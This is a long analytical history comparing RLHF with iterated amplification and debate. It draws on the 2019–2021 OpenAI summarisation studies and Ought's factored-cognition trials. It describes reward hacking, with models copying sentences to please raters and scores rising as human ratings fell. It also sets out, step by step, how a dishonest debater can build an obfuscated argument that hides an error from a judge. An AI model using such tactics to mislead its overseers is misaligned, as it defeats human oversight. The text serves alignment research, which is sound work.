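Success at Go is also little evidence about alignment. Alex Mennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people measure a Go program on a single axis and often don't distinguish its capability from whether it has the right goal. An assistant might get better at answering questions while drifting away from what its users want, and the comparison with Go leaves out this risk.

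Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made a related point in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach. He considered a Go-playing network that picks somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. One could train a new network to produce immediately what the old one reaches after a hundred steps, then run the new one for longer and repeat the process. If the old network's judgement stops improving after a while, the copies will stop there too, and without the result of a game there is no way to tell that they have stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as she likes. He didn't regard this as a serious limit, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually.

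### Whether real tasks come apart

The method rests on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X will do better than a single copy. OpenAI divided this assumption into two parts in its announcement. The person must be able to identify clear, smaller components of any piece of a task, and she must be able to do the smallest pieces herself. To defend a computer network, for example, she might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. For the smallest pieces, she would have to judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

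Christiano and colleagues work through the comparison of two transit designs in more detail. H would ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to others about particular routes and groups of riders, likely demand, and how often the system would break down. The question about cost leads to comparable projects, disruption during construction and how to weigh costs now against costs decades away. Weighing present against future costs requires a value judgement, as do several of the other questions. They hoped X would pick up such judgements from H while it learned to do the analysis.

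H also does not need to read all the material a question depends on. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, H can look at small parts of it and pass on subquestions that depend on even smaller parts, down to isolated facts. In principle, this lets a person oversee work on material she could never take in as a whole.

The 2018 paper defends this assumption mostly by analogy with human organisations, which often do better than any one member. Copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees, because each is trained only to answer the question it gets and so has no career or office politics. The copies can work one after another, so they can also handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. The collaboration can be very inefficient and still work, because if ten copies together do 10% better than one, X has something to learn from.

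The last point is the strongest of these, but it covers only one round. The method needs a gain in every round, and X has to keep most of each gain, or progress stops at the level where splitting questions no longer helps. The analogy with organisations is also weaker than it looks, because employees build up knowledge over years and can usually find out what the work is for, while a copy of X sees only a subquestion and any context passed along with it.

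This was close to Yudkowsky's main complaint. He had pressed Christiano on what such a system would look like before training compressed it, and Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages along, none of whom sees the whole. Yudkowsky doubted that it could be both clever and safe. He argued that good people can operate the parts of a computer by following rules without their goodness affecting what the computer does, because they don't understand what it is computing. By the same argument, if the system's intelligence comes from how the people are arranged rather than from the people themselves, their values can't steer it.

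Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing from good parts to a good whole. In his view, an AI system goes wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, where a search for whatever scores well turns up something harmful. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no such searching, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat. He agreed that amplification fails if the combined system can only become more capable by introducing it. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed.

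Yudkowsky offered a test case for that too. He imagined a sequence of workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He didn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus, unless they were blindly running a program that understood calculus for them. Christiano answered that one could "actually run the experiment", though not with this example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He hoped to find simple tasks where their predictions would differ.

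They also disagreed about distillation, though Christiano conceded more here. Yudkowsky liked the idea of copying human behaviour, because an exact copy of a decent person would be as safe as the person. But he argued that an AI able to make an exact copy would already have to be dangerously powerful, and that an inexact copy might lose that safety. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had never counted on it. He was relying on the amplified overseer to be smarter than the model it was training, so that it could notice when an action had a hidden bad purpose. He was also relying on separate methods to prevent rare but catastrophic failures. He considered both problems hard and unsolved, and said that a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him that he was doomed.

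In the same year, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach could not work. In one reply, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, asked about creative insight. People often think about a problem for weeks before a solution comes to them, and they can't say how they found it, so they can't break the process into subquestions. Translation poses a similar difficulty, because much of a translator's skill is a feel for the language that she couldn't explain piece by piece.

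Christiano answered that he was trying to match what reinforcement learning could do, and that copying human skill raised different problems, some of which might have no clean solution. If a reinforcement learner could discover creative behaviour by trial and error, amplification could in principle run the same search and distil the result. The hard part would be doing so without allowing harmful optimisation. This position is coherent, but it concedes a good deal, because for tasks that depend on tacit skill, a developer might have to choose between splitting the work finely enough to trust the result and getting the best performance available.

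Christiano's post *Capability amplification*, which appeared on LessWrong in January 2019, calls this part of his programme "less tractable than the other research problems I've outlined". He and Yudkowsky agreed that their dispute was mainly technical, and Christiano hoped that experiments could help settle it. The five puzzles could not, because a program had done all the work of breaking questions into smaller ones. An experiment would have to test whether people could do this with real questions.

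## Measurable gains: what each method could show by 2021

A method has a *measurable gain* if it scores better than a credible baseline on a metric that outsiders accept. The baseline is whatever a competent team would otherwise have used. A method without such a gain can still be a good idea, but its supporters have to ask others to trust the argument for it.

At the end of 2018, neither method had shown much measurable gain. Agents trained with RLHF had come close to agents trained on the true score and had occasionally beaten them, and amplification had nearly matched supervised learning on five puzzles. Over the next two years, OpenAI applied RLHF to language models and got a measurable gain on the second attempt. The people interested in amplification spent much of the same period testing whether humans can split hard questions and check the pieces. Their trials were informative but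 produced no comparable result.

### Raters who liked copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million *parameters*, or adjustable values. Christiano and Amodei worked on the paper. The model read a text and wrote a continuation or a summary, and raters from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

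Chasing reward alone can lead a language model to write nonsense that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model, an idea it took from earlier work by Jaques and co-authors:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the model's input, y is its output, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of y under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries β was 0.1, so a summary that had become a thousand times more probable during training lost about 0.7 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1.

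In the easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a style that was either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". After training on 5,000 human choices, it beat the original model 88% of the time on happiness and 86% on description. The original model was a weak baseline because nobody had instructed it to write in either style. The team also trained a model with an automatic reward from a network that could tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, so those choices evidently conveyed something the automatic reward missed. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 brought no further improvement.

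Summarisation was more ambitious. The team used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". It collected 60,000 human labels for each. These are the shares of texts on which raters preferred the RLHF model's summary:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
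| A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row casts doubt on the other two, because raters preferred the result of copying the first three sentences, which takes no learning. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model also copied whole sentences, 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. It had some skill in choosing them, since it skipped greetings and other preambles, but it hardly summarised.

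Copying does help accuracy, because a copied sentence usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset and judged 26 and 29 of the RLHF model's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's, which paraphrased badly and mixed up names. They had instructed raters to penalise errors but had given no instructions about copying, so copying was an easy way for the RLHF model to satisfy the raters.

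Raters preferred a text's opening sentences to a human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick. Agreement was also low. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options about 60% of the time, but with the raters only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. Random guessing would give 25%.

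In the 2019 summarisation experiment, the model trained only with RLHF got very high scores from human raters. But it did worse than the supervised model on both datasets by ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is crude, and the team was not trying to maximise it, but the disagreement left people outside the project with no good reason to believe the raters. The experiment therefore had no acceptable measure of summary quality, and the team itself called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it.

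### A second attempt with better raters

Many of the same researchers tried again the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), and put much of their effort into working with the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly told raters how well they were doing. The raters now chose between two summaries at a time. On a set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a rater was about as good a guide to the researchers' standard as another researcher.

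The team trained only on Reddit posts this time, partly because simple copying did badly on them under the new standard. It used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and collected 64,832 comparisons. Each policy started as a supervised model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries. The team then trained it against a reward model, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from that supervised model.

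Raters compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries from the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The larger RLHF model did better still. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from the larger RLHF model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the human-written ones.

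This gain meets the definition. The supervised baseline was strong, since the same procedure applied to news articles slightly beat the best published ROUGE scores of mid-2019. The size comparison also made the gain easy for any laboratory to understand, because the obvious alternative was to make the model ten times larger, which was very expensive.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether people preferred the RLHF models' summaries partly because they were longer and could hold more information. Correcting for length lowered the models' preference rate by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's lead over the supervised model. The team also had people make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, compared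 with 84.1% for a separate group of humans. When the edits made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans.

The models also did well on news articles, though they had not been trained to summarise them. The larger RLHF model did nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. This is useful evidence against the idea that it had only learned tricks that worked on Reddit.

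The human-written summaries came from Reddit users describing their own posts, often carelessly, so beating them is less impressive than beating a good writer. The supervised model had learned by imitating those same summaries. It would have been fairer to spend the raters' time on writing good summaries and train a supervised model on those, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect them. The 61% and 43% therefore combine the value of learning from comparisons with the value of fresh, carefully supervised human data, and it isn't clear how much each contributed.

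The other weakness, which Christiano had expected from the start, appeared when the team optimized a policy more strongly against an earlier version of the reward model. Human ratings rose at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept climbing. People could read a short post and its summary in about a minute, so the researchers could see this happening and stop in time. They wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and cited the 2018 amplification paper as one approach.

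### Ten minutes each

Nobody had a similar result for amplification. The closest evidence came from trials without machine learning, in which people played the roles of the overseer and the copies of the model. These trials tested *factored cognition*, the idea that people can do complex thinking by dividing it into small, self-contained tasks. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran most of them.

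*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early experiment from the autumn of 2018. Each participant worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The work went much better when someone had isolated a task that required no knowledge of the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

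Losing to a single person does not rule out amplification, because the method can tolerate inefficiency and is meant for much larger groups than a handful of people working for ten minutes each. But the result also gave no reason to believe that amplification would work, and it showed how much of each person's ten minutes can go into understanding the task.

By October 2019, Ought had moved from experiments that break down a task to experiments that break down the evaluation of an expert's work, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). More than 60 participants were together putting in over 150 hours a week.

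The main published result is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

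Ought had enough judgements to evaluate 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one layer of quotations under the claim, the procedure classified 65% of the arguments correctly, and with subclaims in between it classified 69% correctly. Rejecting every argument would have scored 51%. The version with subclaims accepted only one false claim, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

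These modest figures are a best case. At least four people judged each step, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass after seeing the data. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought reported this and called the method "brittle". It also said that the results don't show whether the extra layer of subclaims helped. The difference between 65% and 69% is about two of the 49 arguments. This uncertainty matters for amplification, which relies on further splitting to keep improving accuracy.

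Part of the trouble comes from requiring every step to pass. If a true claim has four steps and each independently has a 90% chance of passing, the claim passes 66% of the time. With twenty steps, it passes only 12% of the time. EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, a small test by an open research group, found something similar when a language model worked through nested arithmetic in steps. The model made more mistakes on deeper problems, and one mistake was enough to make the answer wrong. More reliable judges or a less strict rule for combining steps would help, but a less strict rule also lets more false claims through.

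Some individual failures are more instructive than the percentages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would realise that the activists are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no single 200-character quotation made this clear, so the second expert had no good way to object. Other reviews took two paragraphs of description to convey that a film was good or unusual, and no single sentence would show it alone. Wei Dai had raised a similar worry about translation and insight, but here the problem came up in short reviews for a general audience.

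Ought's experts had written both the claims and the supporting arguments, and were told to choose claims that suited the format, so one might have expected the test to be fairly easy. But Ought had not yet tried larger arguments, clearer instructions or rebuttals in the expert's own words, all of which it thought would improve the results. Owain Evans shared the study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), where Dai later commented that it did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no newer results.

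### A flaw that neither side can find

OpenAI ran its own trials with people on a related method called debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers before a human judge. In debate, an opponent chooses which part of an argument to attack, but like amplification, debate relies on a person being able to settle a large question by looking at small ones.

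Debate already had one encouraging result, from the 2018 experiment in which a neural network judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. This was a clear gain, but the task did not require debate, because an ordinary network that sees the whole image recognises such digits almost perfectly.

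*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials with human debaters and judges in the second half of 2019. The questions were short, tricky ones from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one, and a judge who didn't understand it had to choose.

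The team first planned to compare judges' accuracy with how well they could do before reading anything and after reading a single explanation. It replaced this plan with a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, in at most ten minutes. The target was quicker to check, and the team wanted a format that gave honesty an obvious advantage rather than a slight statistical one. This was a sensible way to find faults, but the team gave up the comparison that outsiders would have found easiest to accept.

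The early formats failed, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. The dishonest debater could avoid a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. The team then required each round to focus on one disputed claim from the round before, and let a debater cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent, who did not know how the argument had developed since. These rules dealt with several kinds of evasion but left a harder problem unsolved.

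In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither knows where it is. The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A debater can use formal logic to build an argument for a false statement F in which the error is hard to find. She picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". One of these must be wrong, but nobody knows which. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if that first claim is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on B. She defends "if A, then F" in the same way, and keeps splitting each claim into two. After ten rounds the argument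 has 1,024 steps, and only one is false. A judge who checked a hundred steps at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments of this type for every physics question they were studying, and that a judge could not tell them from honest ones. The judge can't identify them by length, because an honest explanation for a layperson can also take dozens of steps, all of which have to be right. An expert may sense that an argument approaches the problem in a suspicious way, but that intuition comes from having solved many similar problems, and she can't easily turn it into steps for the judge.

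If nobody can reliably find the flaw in an argument, the judge can trust it only when it is short enough to check almost completely, or when a few errors would not undermine it. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions don't have arguments like that. They had hoped people could verify enormous arguments by looking at a few well-chosen parts, but they now called this overly optimistic.

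The problem carries over to amplification. A reply under the post explains that the overseer may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. This can look exactly like a good split, and telling the two apart may require working through the entire tree of subquestions. The problem didn't arise in the 2018 puzzles because they came with rules for splitting questions.

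How often this would happen in practice is less certain. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and AI systems may be better or worse than people at hiding them. Researchers proposed a debate protocol in 2025 that avoids the problem in theory, provided that the answer isn't sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the steps. The post may have discouraged people from continuing with amplification, but it appeared at the end of 2020, a few months after the summarisation results, so it can't explain why RLHF was already ahead.

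### Tasks without an answer key

The results also differ partly because the methods have different purposes. RLHF trains a system on human judgements, and the same kind of judgement can score the result. A team that collects comparisons for training can collect a few thousand more and report the percentage in which people preferred its system's output. A team that used amplification to design a transit system would have no similar figure to report, even if the design was good.

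Researchers can score amplification on questions with known answers, like the 2018 puzzles, but they could also train a model directly on those answers. Supervised learning is the stronger baseline there, and amplification can be expected to match it at best. Without known answers, researchers can't use supervised learning, but they can't score the results either. It is therefore difficult to show amplification outperforming a baseline on either kind of task, even if the method works.

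In 2017, RLHF was trained on games that already had a score, so it was hard to show what human feedback added. Summarisation was a better test because people can judge a summary more easily than they can write down what makes one good. Models trained to imitate human-written summaries had a real weakness, and raters could see that RLHF improved on them. Amplification also needed a task that people could judge more easily than specify. The closest was OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising whole books, which combined RLHF with a fixed way of dividing up the text.

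In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy proposed a general remedy, which she called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which the model has the potential to do better than one group of people but not as well as a group of experts. The first group tries to get good answers out of the model, using whatever help the method under test allows, and the experts take no part until they grade the answers. In medicine, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model, and doctors would then assess it. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a more capable system, and the experts provide the answer key that would otherwise be missing.

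Sandwiching answers much of the objection that nobody can score amplification. It also makes that objection a less convincing excuse for the earlier trials. Ought had experts who read the whole review and judges who saw only fragments, and OpenAI had debaters who knew the physics and judges who didn't. Both could score answers before Cotra named the approach, and both got weak or negative results.

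Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early sandwiching experiment with a language model in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about long passages that they didn't have time to read properly. When they could talk to a chat assistant that was often wrong, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. Amplification needs this kind of improvement in each round.

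Bowman and colleagues still described chatting with the assistant as a trivial baseline for better methods to beat. The participants did not have to split questions in any set way, and nobody trained the model on the improved answers to see whether the gain would persist in a second round. The experiment also required an assistant with enough knowledge to be useful. GPT-2 would have been a poor candidate in 2019, because before any fine-tuning, only 6 of the 30 Reddit summaries that Ziegler and colleagues checked were accurate.

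## Ease of implementation: what a team had to build

RLHF may have produced convincing results first because it was easier to build. Both methods need people's judgements, a network that imitates those people, and a way of training the main model on the result. Amplification needs several other things, and in 2018 nobody had built them for a realistic task.

### The two lists of parts

RLHF can work with a simple labelling interface. For each text, Ziegler and colleagues needed only the number of the output the rater preferred. They built the reward model from the language model by adding a final layer that produces a single score. They trained the policy with an existing implementation of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept most of its default settings.

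Training the policy was a little more complicated than "standard algorithm" suggests. For their 2020 summarisation paper, Stiennon and colleagues needed four networks to train one policy: the policy, the reward model, the original supervised model (used to penalise drift from it), and a *value network*, which predicts how much reward an unfinished summary will earn. They kept the value network's parameters separate from the policy's because its early updates could otherwise damage what the language model already knew.

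But this equipment stays much the same from task to task. When Ziegler's team moved from cheerful stories to news summaries, it mainly had to change the texts, the instructions and some settings. Amplification requires more design work for each task:

| Part | RLHF | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| People | Raters who choose the better output | People who split questions and combine the replies |
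| Network that imitates them | Reward model | H', which predicts their subquestions and answers |
| Training of the main model | Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | Imitation of the assisted answers, or reinforcement learning on a reward learned from the amplified overseer |
| Training questions | Examples of the task | Examples of the task and of every kind of subquestion it leads to |
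| Protection against errors | Drift penalty and fresh comparisons | Some way to stop wrong replies from spoiling the answers built on them |

The human role is probably the hardest part of iterated amplification to implement. An RLHF rater has to decide which of several summaries is best, while someone in the role of H has to think of a useful subquestion and then decide how to use a model's reply, which may be wrong. The 2018 team avoided this by writing a program to fill the role for each puzzle. Ought's participants often struggled when work was divided among them, even with no model involved.

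Choosing training questions also takes more thought for amplification. An RLHF team can draw posts at random from a large downloaded collection, while the designer of an amplification system also has to cover the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues noted that the mix of questions also determines how X divides its limited capacity, so a poor mix could leave X good at questions that hardly matter.

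Errors can also spread further in amplification than in RLHF. If an RLHF policy writes a bad summary, a rater can mark it down, and the error goes no further. In amplification, a wrong answer to a subquestion can be carried into the answer to the larger question, which then becomes training data.

### Trouble with the simpler method

RLHF was still hard to get working on language models. Much of the trouble in 2019 came from online data collection, in which raters judge the policy's latest outputs while it is still training. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Ziegler's team kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company, retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused the policy's training whenever the labels fell behind.

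A bug in the data collection, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole run, and the team found it hard to work on one part at a time. The team often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then switch back.

The short deadline also made it hard to check the raters. The labelling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions on which its trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The test questions also used outputs from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real questions as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online setting for their failure to notice that raters were rewarding copied sentences.

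Other design choices failed. In an early version, raters gave scores from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed. The team also tried several times to make the reward model and the policy share one network, which would have saved computation. But the policy trained on 2 million examples and the reward model on at most 60,000, and the team couldn't find a way to train both well without the reward model overfitting, or memorising its examples.

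The strangest failure came from a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model was supposed to write positive, happy continuations, and raters were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. With the reward reversed, the model learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

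Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so the next year. Stiennon and colleagues gathered a batch of comparisons, trained a reward model on everything collected so far, trained the policy against it, and repeated the process. Working in batches gave them time to check the raters and let them test each part separately.

Amplification would probably have run into the same difficulties, and some would have been worse. The 2018 system also ran its processes in parallel, but its H was a program, so the team didn't have to deal with slow answers or boredom. With people in that role, the team would have needed to check whether each person had asked sensible questions, which is much harder than checking a choice between four summaries. Batches would have helped here as well.

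### Was RLHF the first stage of amplification?

A more basic reason for starting with RLHF is that amplification also depends on expensive judgements, as Christiano points out. He writes that OpenAI "obviously" couldn't implement anything "more fancy than RLHF" first. A team that can't yet train a model on several thousand simple human judgements is unlikely to succeed when each judgement also requires an exchange with several copies of the model.

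In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues thought many applications would need a learned reward, which would come from the amplified overseer. This amounts to RLHF with an assisted rater, so a team would have to build everything RLHF requires and then add the assistance.

After the 2017 paper, Christiano planned to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. A small RLHF prototype from mid-2017, which used an older kind of language model, hadn't looked promising enough to scale up. The team behind the 2019 work then had to build a good deal of infrastructure for large language models while others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. Christiano says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. If he was counting from mid-2017, the amplification prototype would have been due in early 2021.

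His argument is too strong if he means that nobody could have tried amplification first. The 2018 version used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Researchers were already fine-tuning language models on example texts, so a team could have asked people to break down questions and trained a model to imitate them. The team would still have needed good raters, a way to check their work and a capable language model. The RLHF projects supplied all of these, so amplification's dependence on RLHF was more practical than logical.

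RLHF may have been adopted as a step toward amplification rather than as an alternative to it. This fits the years up to 2020 well, when several people were involved in both and expected RLHF to lead to amplification. It doesn't explain why amplification did not follow. A team can stop at any stage that is already useful, and RLHF was useful without the rest of the plan. Christiano recalls that once the 2020 work seemed ready for production, some of the team began applying it there and eventually became a separate group. Others began to study tasks in which people needed an AI system's help with the subtasks.

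### Summaries of summaries

This second line of work led to a large trial that combined RLHF with decomposition. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Christiano and Leike managed the team.

The models could take in only 2,048 *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, at a time. A program therefore cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave about 200 passages on average, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries. Two more rounds usually reduced these to a single summary of the book. To help the model follow the story, the program gave it as many earlier summaries from the same round as would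 fit.

This fixed decomposition removed two of amplification's most awkward requirements. Nobody had to learn how to split questions or work out which subquestions might arise, because the program always cut the text in the same way and every subtask was to summarise a piece of text. One model could therefore learn all the subtasks.

The team largely followed the 2020 training procedure, except that its own labellers wrote the summaries the model first learned to imitate. Above the lowest level, the labellers read the model's summaries of the passages instead of the passages themselves. This let them judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading the stretch itself, which for a whole novel would have taken many hours.

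Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, trained from the lowest level upwards. A labeller using the model's summaries is an amplified overseer, and the reward model learns from her choices, much as the 2018 paper predicted. But she couldn't ask the model questions. The team also left out distillation, so the finished system still had to work through every passage and level to summarise a book.

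The upper levels were harder to train because their input came from the model. Whenever the team improved the passage summaries, the next level received text unlike any it had trained on. The same problem had arisen with H' in 2018. The team therefore started with the opening passages of each book, then added the first summary of summaries, and trained on all levels only when the results looked good enough.

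### How good the summaries were

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human-written summaries averaged about a 6, and the model's average was well below that. It did better with nonfiction. The six nonfiction books in the test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th of the 40 by the average rating of the models' summaries.

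The 175-billion-parameter models trained with RLHF clearly beat the one that only imitated human summaries, but they had also seen more data, so the team compared smaller models trained on single passages with equal numbers of labels. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as many labels, the two approaches were about equal. Comparisons were therefore worth more than good examples once the model was fairly competent, which the 2020 study had not tested. This also supports Christiano's view that RLHF should come before amplification, since an amplification system that relied on imitation alone would probably have produced worse summaries.

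The results for decomposition were less encouraging. Models trained only on the opening passages and the first summary of summaries did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last of the large models trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons, including that labellers agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made the training signal poorer at the upper levels. But they had no good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug or an unlucky run.

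A model trained on the start of a book could summarise the rest, which is encouraging. But amplification is supposed to keep improving a model as its training moves up to larger questions, and in this trial most of the benefit came from the lowest two levels, where the work was closest to ordinary RLHF.

### Where coherence failed

The summaries often read like lists of events. Labellers reported that the model mixed up characters, got relationships wrong, handled flashbacks badly and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Scores for whole books were much lower than for any individual subtask, because the final summary contained mistakes from every level.

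Some of these mistakes occurred because the model saw a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would have had no reason to doubt the proposal in the summary. She might have preferred a summary that gave it more space, since a proposal is an important event in a novel.

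Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, even when that text was also a summary. They thought it might have been better to let labellers go back to the book when something looked confusing or contradictory, especially if the model could also answer questions about it. This would have added some of the checking that amplification relies on, but they decided against it because their models had short context windows and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

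Other mistakes would be difficult to fix even with this kind of checking. In a mystery, a detail from chapter 2 may matter only because of chapter 30, so a model that summarises chapter 2 without seeing chapter 30 may leave it out. A growing resentment between two characters may show in dozens of small remarks, none important enough to put in a chapter summary. Ought had found the same problem in film reviews only a few paragraphs long.

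A small side experiment suggests that a less rigid method might have done better. The team took 100 questions about books and film scripts and included the relevant question at every step, so the model could look for the answer in each passage. The final texts contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This method is closer to amplification, in which each subquestion has a purpose, but the model had to go through the whole book or script again for every question.

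### Why it did not become a product method

OpenAI presented its book-summarization project as a test of ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks, and the results gave product teams little reason to adopt the method. Wu and colleagues warned against using the models where accuracy mattered. The fixed decomposition worked only for summaries, so a team that wanted help with legal advice or programming would have had to design another. RLHF, by contrast, could improve answers to many kinds of request with the same basic setup.

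Distillation might have made the method more attractive by producing a model that could summarise a book in one step, but that model would have needed a context window large enough for a whole book. The average book in the trial was roughly 120,000 tokens long, nearly 60 times the size of GPT-3's context window. Wu and colleagues also expected distillation to save little computing, because most of the computing went into reading the original passages, which the new model would also have to read.

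Longer context windows can't explain why OpenAI didn't adopt the method in 2021, when its models still had short windows and the method had the least competition. Only later could many models take in a whole novel without anyone having to cut it up.

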